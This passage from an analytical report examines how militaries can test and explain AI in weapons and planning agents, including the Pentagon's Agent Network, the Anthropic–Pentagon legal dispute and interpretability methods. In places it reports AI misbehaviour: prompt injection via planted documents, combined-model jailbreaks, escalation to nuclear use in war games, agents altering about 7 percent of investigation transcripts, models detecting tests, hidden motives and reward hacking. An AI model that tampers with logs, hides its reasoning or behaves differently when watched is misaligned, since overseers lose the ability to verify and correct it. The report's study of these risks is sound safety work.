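With these invented numbers, short tests do better than long ones in every row, and fielding an update at once is best only when delay does great harm. The real values are uncertain, especially *q*, which a military can estimate only if it records how often its tests have caught bad updates. Officials who count the soldiers lost to delay but not the civilians killed by faulty updates will set *h* too low.

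The kind of change matters as well as its urgency. A commander can forbid launches near towns, or shorten the permitted search from 40 minutes to ten, the same afternoon, because neither order alters the recogniser. Retraining the recogniser to avoid ambulances could change how the munition treats buses, so it needs at least a regression test first, even though its aim is just as cautious. An update that adds a new type of target puts more people at risk if it is wrong, so it should wait for trials against the civilian vehicles that most resemble that target.

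## Can tests vouch for language-model agents in command and targeting?

Tests can support narrow claims about language-model agents, such as that an agent never takes certain forbidden actions. Published methods cannot yet support the broad claim that an agent will plan well in a war. An agent may take dozens of steps between receiving a commander's request and presenting options, choosing its own sources, drawing on memories of earlier work and handing tasks to other agents. The system in use can therefore differ from the one that passed testing, even if nobody has retrained the model.

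### Agent Network

The Pentagon's Agent Network, launched on 25 June 2026, is the second of seven "pace-setting" AI projects, according to MeriTalk. The Pentagon's AI office leads it with the US military commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The Department of War expects it to shorten the time between spotting a critical development and acting on it. The network is meant to give commanders targeting options "within seconds", according to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026). The Pentagon says it does not select or strike targets autonomously.

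The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding. According to CDO Magazine, these steps are meant to ensure that the network is effective and meets US legal and ethical standards. The promise matters because the autonomous weapons directive and its testing rules don't cover a planning tool that is separate from any weapon, but as worded it sets no minimum standard for passing the tests.

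Speed is the easiest benefit to demonstrate. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes a two-week US Air Force experiment with AI tools in Las Vegas. Colonel John Ohlund concluded that varied tools could work together to "accelerate the kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. But if a bad option arrives in ten seconds instead of an hour, staff have less time to notice the problem.

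### Why testers have to examine the whole chain

Testers can assess an image classifier by showing it a picture and checking the label. A planning agent, however, might search a database, read and summarise six reports, ask another agent about fuel and revise its plan before producing an answer. Richard and colleagues call this sequence a trajectory and argue that it is what testers should assess.

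The chance of completing a series of steps without an error falls as the series gets longer. At 99 percent reliability per step, the chance of completing 50 independent steps without an error is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

An agent that makes one error in 100 steps might look excellent in a test of single answers, but four out of ten of its plans could still contain at least one error.

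The calculation is only a rough guide, because each output becomes part of the next input, so the steps are not independent. More than 61 percent of runs will be free of errors if the errors cluster in a few confusing situations, and fewer will be if the agent works less well as its notes grow longer. Some errors are harmless, and an agent may correct others. If it corrected half of its errors, the share of runs without an uncorrected error would rise to about 78 percent. Testers can't find out which of these effects is strongest by testing steps separately, so they have to run the whole chain many times.

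Tests also have to examine how the agent reached its answer. An agent planning a route from last month's map might still recommend the right road if that road hasn't changed. A test that scores only the recommendation would count this as a success, even though relying on an old map could later send a convoy toward a bridge that has since been destroyed.

### Eight assumptions behind ordinary tests

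Richard and colleagues screened 26 documents, mainly from US, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 testing and evaluation practices. They then asked what each practice takes for granted about the system being tested. They found eight assumptions and concluded that agents weaken all of them:

| Assumption | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|
| Testers can divide behaviour into classes and sample each | The agent devises new actions, and actions that look alike can have very different consequences |
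| Testers know the inputs in advance | The agent chooses which sources to consult while it runs |
| The connected tools and systems stay the same | Users can add tools, databases or other agents after approval |
| Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | A small early difference can change every later step |
| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Stored memories alter behaviour without a new software version |
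| The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders its priorities as the situation develops |
| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents pass each other free text that nobody specified beforehand |
| An operator can supervise the system | The agent is opaque and may produce recommendations faster than people can examine them |

For example, an agent that allocates forces might propose moving a maintenance unit between rear areas. It might also propose moving the unit that screens the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who treats both as "unit reassignments" and samples only one could easily miss the dangerous one.

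An agent that chooses its own sources is open to a kind of attack that a radar or a gun does not face. A language model reads instructions and information as the same kind of text, so an enemy could plant a document containing an order, and the agent might follow it. A filter that checks the document's format would let it through.

A less visible problem is that an agent's memory can mix guesses with observations. If an agent tracks ship movements across several watches, the officer who takes over at midnight may be unable to tell the agent's guesses from radar contacts.

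A change of priorities can be equally hard to judge. An agent might recommend moving supplies from one brigade to another because new intelligence justifies it or because it has misunderstood what the commander wants, and the recommendation would look the same in both cases.

Richard and colleagues used public documents and about a dozen interviews, so classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems they identify. They also inferred the weaknesses mainly from how agents and test methods work, and did not run a command system to measure them. Their conclusion gives strong reason to question broad claims based on test results, but it does not show how often any particular agent fails.

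### Planning the defence of a port

One of the study's five command scenarios involves a planning agent that receives an objective and develops options over several sessions. It stores its earlier plans and updates them without being asked. It assigns supply, strikes and reconnaissance to three subagents, then combines their answers. The following details are invented to show how such a system could fail and how testers might detect the failure.

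A commander asks for ways to stop an enemy brigade from reaching a port before Friday. The supply agent plans to bring fuel along the coast road to the port's defenders on Thursday. The strike agent proposes collapsing a tunnel on that road on Wednesday night to block the enemy. The reconnaissance agent sends the only available drone to an inland road, where an earlier report placed enemy tanks.

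Each answer is reasonable by itself, and each agent might pass a test of its own speciality. Acting on all the answers together would cut off the defenders' fuel and strike a tunnel that nobody is watching. The coordinating agent describes this option as feasible, with no civilians reported nearby. That is accurate, but only because nobody has looked, and families may be sheltering in the tunnel.

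On Tuesday an intelligence officer withdraws the report about the tanks. The coordinating agent deletes it, but the reconnaissance agent has already written a summary based on it and keeps the drone over the inland road. Meanwhile, a second headquarters gives an identical system the same starting information and receives a different plan, though neither staff has made a mistake.

An evaluation team would first write down this system's permitted role, such as advising one headquarters on operations of up to five days using a stated list of sources. The team would then run the port scenario repeatedly with the same model, tools and starting memory, recording every step. If the strike blocked the fuel route in 6 of 30 runs, the measured rate would be 20 percent, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 39 percent.

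The team should also fail any run in which the coordinating agent never compares the subagents' assumptions, even if their plans happen to agree. The team could also insert a false report, withdraw it halfway through the run and then search every agent's memory for anything derived from it. This search would reveal the summary that kept the drone in the wrong place.

Run-time assurance, which kept the X-62A within its flight limits, could also help. Engineers could add a program that withholds any strike option unless someone has observed the site within the past hour. If the observation log was accurate, the program would withhold the tunnel strike no matter how persuasive the arguments the agents generated for it.

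If the headquarters later adds a fourth agent, for electronic warfare, the team has to test the whole group again, because testing the new agent alone would not show whether its jamming plan blinds the drone.

### Ten narrower claims

An assurance case for the port planner could not rest on the claim that it "plans safely". Richard and colleagues propose ten smaller claims for agents of this kind and examine what evidence could support each:

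| Claim | Possible evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is trusted only for a stated role and setting | Scenarios sampled from that setting | An enemy makes the setting hard to define |
| Testers can recognise a bad plan behind an acceptable answer | Review of each recorded step | Expert review is slow, and automated judges are unreliable |
| Rules are checked before high-consequence actions | A program that blocks forbidden actions | Broad mission goals are too vague to turn into rules |
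| Testers can distinguish a real change in behaviour from normal variation | Many runs from the same starting point | A good average can hide instability in particular cases |
| Testers can find the cause of a change and judge whether it was justified | Logs, replays and controlled changes to memory | A log shows what the agent used, not what caused the change |
| Corrections reach everything that depends on bad information in time | Records linking each belief to later summaries and actions | Harm may occur before every copy is corrected |
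| Evidence about single agents is re-established for the group | The same scenarios with different models and structures | Nobody has validated the shortcuts that keep the number of tests manageable |
| Testers can observe and test messages between agents | Deliberately distorted messages | Standard formats for delegation are still emerging |
| Testers can trace a failure and measure how it spreads | Known errors inserted at handovers | Checks at handovers can miss a well-formed but false message |
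| Testers can detect new abilities or goals that arise in the group | Monitoring for changes in how agents interact | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

Richard and colleagues consider four kinds of claim, all used in the port example, recoverable if the methods mature: a bounded role, correctness judged over the whole trajectory, rules enforced while the agent runs, and a measured range of variation between runs. They find no support in the public record for a broad claim about how an entire system will behave.

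Testing even the recoverable claims requires better tools. Reading every step of thousands of runs would take people too long, so developers use other language models as judges. Research cited in the study found that altering an agent's written reasoning, while leaving its actions unchanged, could raise a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 percent. Rewording the marking instructions can also change the verdict. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend using such judges to explore and sort results, not to certify agents.

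Evidence about groups of agents is weaker still. In an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, which the study also cites, two models each complied with fewer than 3 percent of harmful requests when attacked separately. An attacker who combined them obtained harmful outputs 43 percent of the time. The attacker chose that combination, so the figure doesn't predict how often an ordinary planning system would fail, but it shows that models that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Improvement is also hard to measure. For seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than the normal variation between runs.

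The study does not assess one of its eight assumptions, that an operator can supervise the system. Testing this requires experiments with people and a known level of agent performance against which to judge how much they rely on the agent. The omission matters for Agent Network because the Pentagon's assurance that the network does not select targets depends on officers making real choices between its options. An approval rate of 99 percent could mean that the options are excellent or that officers approve them without reading them. Recording when officers reject an option, and why, would help distinguish the two.

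The study also doesn't set an acceptable failure rate and leaves that decision to the officials who field the system. For uncertainty that testing cannot remove, Richard and colleagues suggest giving evidence an expiry condition and naming someone responsible for what remains unknown. For example, the port planner's approval might lapse when its memory reaches a certain size or the headquarters connects a new database.

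### What war games can show

War games come closer than single questions to testing a whole trajectory, because each decision changes the situation the model faces next. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models in simulated international crises. In each simulation, one model controlled eight fictional nations for 14 turns and chose from a list of actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons.

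In a more recent study, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models play opposing leaders in 21 nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of them, and no model chose to surrender or give way. Each pair of models met only a handful of times, however, and the models were playing national leaders in a fictional contest rather than preparing options for a staff. Their readiness to escalate may also partly reflect how the game described the choices.

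These results don't show whether people would have done better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but differed on particular actions and could be more aggressive. Such a comparison is more useful to an official deciding whether to field a model than a count of simulated nuclear strikes, though experts' choices in a game are an imperfect guide to what they would do in a war.

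War games can therefore expose dangerous tendencies, but they can't provide a failure rate for Agent Network. Its agents would have different tools, instructions and information from the models in the games, and officers would review their proposals. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* raises this concern about military testing.

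### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Whether language models are reliable enough for autonomous weapons became a legal dispute in 2026. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, by Anthropic's chief executive, lists intelligence analysis and operational planning among Claude's uses. The contract terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

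In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions on the use of Claude with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, including one on autonomous weapons, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for use in autonomous weapons, given how grave a mistake could be. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the limits came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". The company also objected on ethical grounds, saying that removing the limits would contradict its values.

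Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" at a meeting in February 2026 but said that no supplier would have a veto over the department. The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and their appointees decide how the military fights, and that troops need to know their software will work. According to Under Secretary Emil Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in a December meeting that the department would need to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. An officer in the middle of an operation could hardly depend on such a call. Thayer (2026) makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* about the uncertainty that arises when a vendor reserves control over lawful uses.

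On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. In a memorandum, the Pentagon warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war, and that the model might "drift" as the company introduced new data.

Judge Rita Lin rejected that reasoning on 27 August. She found it undisputed that Anthropic could not view, change or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left distrust of the company as its main argument. Lin struck down the designation under one of the laws as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, but confirmed that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers.

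The order also describes how Claude is tested for military use. Before each new model enters service, cloud companies and the Pentagon test its security and evaluate it independently. Evaluators give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with earlier baselines and human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise this work. Such tests can reveal faults in a new model, but prompts and answers alone reveal little about an agent that the military later builds around it. Lin's finding that a deployed model does not change by itself applies only to the weights, not to an agent's memory and tools.

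A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September and upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found it reasonable to worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas had said the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao had called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

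Anthropic thus treated the model's unpredictability as a reason to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon and the appeals judges treated it as a reason to distrust a supplier that sets limits. But a competitor's model may be just as unpredictable, and a contract that permits every lawful use would not make it more reliable. Testers can examine the Pentagon's worry about refusals directly by giving the model thousands of lawful military requests and counting how many it declines. They could measure its errors in simulated targeting in the same way. Officials could use both results to help judge whether the limits were sensible, though not to decide who should set them.

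On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

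In May, without waiting for the courts, the Pentagon reached an agreement with other AI companies for "lawful operational use" of their models (The Washington Times, 2026). As of September, it planned to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026). Each replacement model, and every agent built on it, needs its own evaluation.

### The Minab school strike

It can be hard to establish what part such software played in a decision. One example is a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. US forces were using Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, Maven, which reportedly ran Claude at the time.

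Accounts of the cause differ. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

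The public therefore does not know whether the software proposed the school as a target, repeated an old database entry or had no part in the choice. If an old entry caused the strike, testers should check whether the system warns officers that its information is out of date, because a model that handled every test prompt correctly could still have passed the error on. If officers ignored a correct warning, the fault would lie in the supervision that Richard and colleagues did not assess. Investigators could distinguish these cases only if the military kept records of what the system retrieved and displayed and how long officers spent reviewing it.

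## What would an interpretability requirement have to show?

The US directive requires that "relevant personnel" be able to inspect, audit and explain a weapon's technology and data sources. No weapon can clearly fail this requirement, because the clause doesn't say who those people are or how to measure whether the requirement is met. A testable version would require the developer to state what causes the agent's most dangerous choices, and testers to alter that cause and check whether the agent's behaviour changes as predicted. Current methods can't fully explain a large network, but they can already detect some cases where a network scores well on tests for the wrong reasons.

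### Who needs to know what

The Department of Defense directive requires explainable technologies, but only those "appropriate" to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement or outside interference. A munition that seeks out vehicles near villages should therefore meet a higher standard than a jammer. Under the directive, people must be able to explain the technology, so a weapon that displayed a reason for every attack might still fall short if no engineer could vouch for the reasons.

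Different people need different information:

| Person | Question | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | Which untested conditions are likely to cause failures? | Causes of the agent's choices, confirmed by experiment |
| Reviewing lawyer | Could something about an ambulance or a bus trigger an attack? | The same, for protected objects, with error rates |
| Commander | Where should the unit not use it? | A short list of limits, with the reason for each |
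| Operator | What is it doing, and should I stop it? | Its status, its target and a fact or two to check |
| Accident investigator | What did it sense, and what made it attack? | Recorded inputs and a copy of the software to replay them |

The directive is most specific about operators. Their controls must show which actions the weapon will perform, give "transparent feedback on system status" and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. None of these rules requires the controls to show why the weapon made a particular choice, and only experiments with users can show whether an explanation would help.

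The nonbinding AI guidebook uses the word "visibility" for testers' access to information about how a model reaches its decisions. The Department of Defense points out that testers can try only a small share of the possible inputs, so a model may pass by luck. Testers therefore need evidence that the model decides "for the right reasons".

### Models simple enough to read

A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no rules, so an engineer can follow the rules that led to any output. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (2023) describes a way to use such a tree to train an agent to fly fast jets. An expert compares pairs of simulated flights, software turns those preferences into a tree that scores flights, and the agent trains to earn high scores.

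A reviewer could read such a tree and notice, for example, that it contains no penalty for flying low. But reading the goal isn't enough to understand the agent that pursues it, which may find ways of scoring well that the expert never saw.

Trees also become hard to read as they grow, since ten levels of questions can lead to 1,024 endings. They work poorly on images because a radar image of 128 by 128 pixels contains 16,384 numbers, and a short list of rules about single pixels is unlikely to recognise a tank. Engineers could give the tree measurements instead, such as the vehicle's length, but if a neural network makes the measurements, that step is still unreadable. Brookings' *The testing and explainability challenge facing human-machine teaming* describes a trade-off in which more complex models tend to be more accurate but harder to explain.

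### Maps of which inputs mattered

When a model is too complex to understand directly, testers can estimate which parts of an input affected the output. A saliency map shows how sensitive the output is to a slight change in each pixel. For a network *f* and pixel *x*ᵢ, this sensitivity is the slope ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ, and the pixels with the steepest slopes stand out on the map. LIME, another method in the guidebook, repeatedly alters or removes parts of the image and fits a simple linear model to the results.

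Shapley values divide the credit for an output among parts of the input. Suppose a recogniser's score for "tank" is 0 when testers blank out both the vehicle and the background, 6 when only the vehicle is visible, 3 when only the background is visible, and 10 when both are. Restoring the vehicle raises the score by 6 if testers do it first and by 7 if they do it second, so the vehicle's Shapley value is the average, 6.5. The background's value is 3.5, or 35 percent of the total score of 10.

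In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) applied this method to eight networks trained on MSTAR, a widely used set of radar images of military vehicles. The networks classified 93 to 98 percent of test images correctly, but the ground around the vehicles accounted for 27 to 50 percent of the credit. Each vehicle type had slightly different ground around it in both the training and test images. The network with the highest test accuracy relied on the ground most.

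A saliency map can highlight a tank without showing whether the network used the tank's shape or only its brightness. The map also describes the effect of tiny changes to the image, so it may not predict what happens when the whole vehicle is removed. To calculate a Shapley value, testers have to fill each region they remove with something, such as black or random noise, and their choice can affect the result.

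Researchers can compare a learned pilot's chosen action with the alternatives. *Fighter Jet Navigation and Combat using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Explainable AI* (2025) does this for a simulated jet, using average rewards over 1,000 episodes. When the agent chose to shoot, shooting earned a higher reward than the other actions would have. This shows that the choice was good by the designers' measure, but not what prompted it. The agent might have fired because its opponent was in range or because its opponent had started to turn. If the two always coincided in the simulator, comparing rewards could not show which one prompted the shot.

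### Looking inside the network

Probes are small classifiers that detect a concept in a network's activations, the numbers it calculates between input and output. If *h* is the list of activations, a simple probe calculates *w* · *h* + *b* and classifies the concept as present when the result is above zero. Engineers set *w* and *b* using labelled examples. They could train a probe on a target recogniser's activations to detect red cross markings, or on an AI pilot's activations to detect an approaching missile.

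A successful probe shows that the network contains the information, but the network may not use it. A recogniser could register a red cross and still label the ambulance a troop carrier. To find out whether the red cross affects the label, testers would have to change the activations that represent it and see whether the label changes.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already deployed probes on language models to counter misuse, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of recent papers. The review also reports that known tricks still got past each method Google DeepMind tested more than 1 percent of the time. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect when a model is cheating on a task to earn a reward. Testers could try the same approach on an AI pilot, since exploiting an error in its simulator is a similar kind of cheating. Single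 neurons can also serve as detectors without any training. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that such neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than trained classifiers.

A more ambitious aim is to trace the whole calculation. Researchers split activations into recurring features, which might correspond to snow or a gun barrel, and follow how these combine to produce an output. A complete account would explain how a recognition system identifies troop carriers, including in conditions nobody had tested.

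Two leading teams have turned away from that aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team has moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more specific problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic already runs monitors based on some of its tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. These researchers have full access to their own models, so a weapons tester with less access and less specialist help is unlikely to do better.

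Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that translates a model's activations into sentences. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to rebuild the activation from the words alone. A description counts as good if the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Anthropic tested the tool on a model it had trained to have a hidden motive. Even with the tool, auditors identified the motive only 12 to 15 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent without it. The descriptions sometimes include plainly false details, so Anthropic tries to confirm findings by other methods.

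### Written reasoning and logs

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives reviewers of a planning agent text to examine that an image recogniser does not provide. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend monitoring this text but warn that monitoring misses some misbehaviour and may become less useful as developers change their models. There are signs that it is becoming less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

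A model can give a clear reason for its choice that is wrong. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When they swapped the men and women, so that swerving would kill the men, it chose to swerve. An officer who read only the first answer would have expected the model to continue both times.

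Logs record what happened, so they are most useful to investigators. In its AI guidebook, the Department of Defense compares them to flight recorders and suggests keeping diagnostic equipment in fielded systems, even though it adds weight and needs power and cooling. A useful log for a munition would contain the sensor images, the outputs, the software version and any alarms. Saving one 128-by-128-pixel image a second, at one byte per pixel, would take about 39 megabytes for a 40-minute search. That is easy to store, but the munition destroys itself. It would therefore have to transmit at least the images of vehicles it marked, perhaps through jamming.

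Something outside the agent's control should write the log. Henry (2026) reports in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that in an investigation of AI agents that broke into another company's systems, the agents had altered about 7 percent of the transcripts examined. An accurate log is useful mainly because investigators can rerun the same image through the same software, change part of the image, and see whether the munition would still have attacked.

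### A test that an explanation can fail

Testers can check any claim about what caused an agent's action, whether it comes from a saliency map, a probe or the agent's own words, by altering the stated cause. The explanation passes if people can use it to predict what the agent then does. For example, if a developer says a learned pilot broke left because a missile was approaching, testers can replay the fight in the simulator without the missile. If the agent still breaks left, the explanation is probably wrong.

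The idea comes partly from military research. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that DARPA's explainable-AI programme defined a similar measure, a user's ability to predict a model's behaviour from its explanation. The Pentagon's AI guidebook also recommends metamorphic testing, in which testers change an input in a way that should either shift the output in a known direction or leave it unchanged.

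For example, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found in *Would this change your answer?* that in 26 of 30 attempts, the language model Gemma misstated the range of numbers a short function could return. They suspected that the input names "max" and "min" had misled the model. When they renamed the inputs "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts.

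Karvonen and colleagues then used thousands of such experiments to evaluate three tools that read activations, including natural-language autoencoders. An AI predictor forecast the effect of an edit no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For the autoencoders, an explicit statement that one caused the other appeared in only 0.6 percent of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour.

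Models' own explanations did better in the study by Mayne and colleagues. They had predictors forecast a model's answer to an altered question, first without its explanation and then with it. If *A*₀ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and *A*₁ their accuracy with it, the gain is:

gain = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 85 percent, for example, it removes half of the errors, so the gain is 0.5. Across 18 models and 7,000 altered questions about health, business and ethics, the gain ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. The explanations were therefore informative, but 5 to 15 percent of them led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

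A requirement for a combat agent could combine these methods, with illustrative pass marks:

1. For each behaviour that could kill the wrong people, the developer states what causes it and what makes no difference.
2. An independent team alters both kinds of feature in cases the developer has not seen.
3. Predictors forecast each result without the explanation and then with it.
4. The explanation passes if at least 90 percent of the forecasts made with it are right, the gain is at least 0.5, and no wrong forecast hides an attack on a protected object.

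The comparison in the third step matters because some results are obvious even without the explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same two phases to isolate what the explanation adds. At least some of the predictors should be people, because *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* reports that language models can predict results without relying on the explanation.

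The test can mislead when a recogniser can identify a tank by either its hull or its turret. Hiding only the hull may not change the recogniser's answer, and testers could wrongly conclude that the hull doesn't matter. They therefore need to alter features together as well as one at a time. An explanation can also pass every edit that testers try and fail on one they didn't think of.

### A recogniser that relies on the ground

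The radar images that Li, Yang and colleagues studied show why this test is needed. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a modern network on the same set after blanking out the middle of every image, which removed the vehicle. The network still identified which of ten vehicle types had been in the image 73 percent of the time, against 10 percent for guessing. This shows that the background contains enough information to identify the vehicles, but not that a network trained on whole images would use it. As evidence that a network does use it, Shaya cites an earlier experiment by Belloni and colleagues, in which removing the background cut an already trained network's accuracy from 98 to 33 percent, almost as much as removing the target did.

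Now suppose the developer of a munition claims that its recogniser identifies troop carriers by the shape of their hulls. In the training images, most troop carriers stood on dirt and most buses on tarmac. Testers take 200 images of each and move the vehicles onto other ground. These are hypothetical results:

| Image | Forecast from the explanation | Share marked as troop carriers |
|---|---|---|
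| Troop carrier on dirt, unedited | – | 95% |
| Troop carrier on a different patch of dirt | No change | 94% |
| Troop carrier on tarmac | No change | 38% |
| Bus on tarmac, unedited | – | 1% |
| Bus on dirt | No change | 55% |
| Dirt with no vehicle | Almost none marked | 48% |

The explanation fails. Moving a vehicle between dirt and tarmac changes the share by 54 to 57 percentage points, while replacing a bus with a troop carrier on the same ground changes it by only 37 to 40. The recogniser uses both the vehicle and the ground, but the ground matters more. The bus on dirt should especially concern a lawyer, because buses use dirt roads.

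The second row is a check on whether the editing itself caused the drop to 38 percent. If moving a troop carrier to another patch of dirt had also cut the share that far, the recogniser might have been reacting to the edges of the pasted vehicle. Shaya ran a comparable check by training a network on only the outline of the blanked area, and that network did little better than guessing.

Testers can confirm the result with real vehicles, and they need few trials because the effect is so large. Suppose they fly the munition past troop carriers on tarmac in ten independent encounters. If the recogniser marks 95 percent of such carriers, as the developer claims, it has a more than 99 percent chance of marking at least seven of the ten. If it marks only 38 percent, as it did in the edited images, that chance is about 4 percent. Ten flights can therefore test this explanation fairly well, but they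 are far too few to measure a failure rate of 1 percent.

Testers should check their interpretability tools as well as the recogniser. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) describes planting a background cue in radar images, in one case a single pixel linked to the type of target, and then examining the trained classifier's internal measures. A test team could do the same with a copy of the munition's recogniser. A tool that misses a planted cue is unlikely to find accidental ones reliably.

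Once engineers know the cause, they can try to remove it. In *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023), retraining reduced the background's share of the credit from more than 20 percent in every network to less than 10 percent. But removing one bad cause may leave others. Shaya also trained networks on a newer set of radar images and tested them in scenes they had not seen. Accuracy on whole images was 97 percent in the training scenes but 23 percent in the new ones. Showing only the vehicle raised accuracy in the new scenes to 31 percent, so the background caused some of the loss, but most of it had another cause.

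### Is reliable behaviour enough?

Some people would judge an agent only by what it does. Militaries trust human pilots without knowing how their brains work, and could trust an agent with a good record in the same way. The weakness of current tools supports this view. Explanations can be wrong, a simpler model may miss more targets, and a developer could spend months explaining a recogniser when extra flights would reveal more. Testers with access to an agent can also run the altered cases directly, which Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge makes prediction of limited use in itself.

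But testers need to know which cases to run. An autonomous weapon may face billions of combinations of conditions, and a true statement such as "it relies on the ground" identifies a whole group of combinations in which the weapon is likely to fail. Without that statement, testers who flew only over dirt could collect 299 clean flights and learn nothing about tarmac. The comparison with pilots is also limited, because instructors know from long experience roughly how people fail, and a person who can recognise a tank on dirt will almost certainly recognise it on a road.

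Two systems can get the same score for different reasons. Shaya compared two networks that both classified 99 percent of ordinary test images correctly. When trained and tested with the vehicles blanked out, one reached 73 percent and the other 79 percent, so the second was better at exploiting the background. A mistake can even count as a success. Brookings gives the example of a vision system that picks the wrong building for an airstrike when enemy fighters happen to be inside that one too.

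Good behaviour in tests is even weaker evidence for language models, because they may detect that they are being tested. In trials of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, Anthropic's tool found signs 16 percent of the time that Claude suspected a test, although Claude never wrote this down. It found such signs in less than 1 percent of ordinary use. If an agent behaves differently when it detects a test, more tests of the same kind won't show how it will behave when deployed in a headquarters.

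The case for requiring interpretability is therefore strong, but it supports using the results mainly to find faults. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, but thinks that failing to find any "tells us little", as Henry (2026) quotes in *Whatever the Odds*. A calculation shows why. Suppose officials think there is a 10 percent chance that a planning agent has a hidden fault, and that their tool would find it 15 percent of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the tool finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls only to:

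(0.10 × 0.85) / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90) ≈ 8.6%

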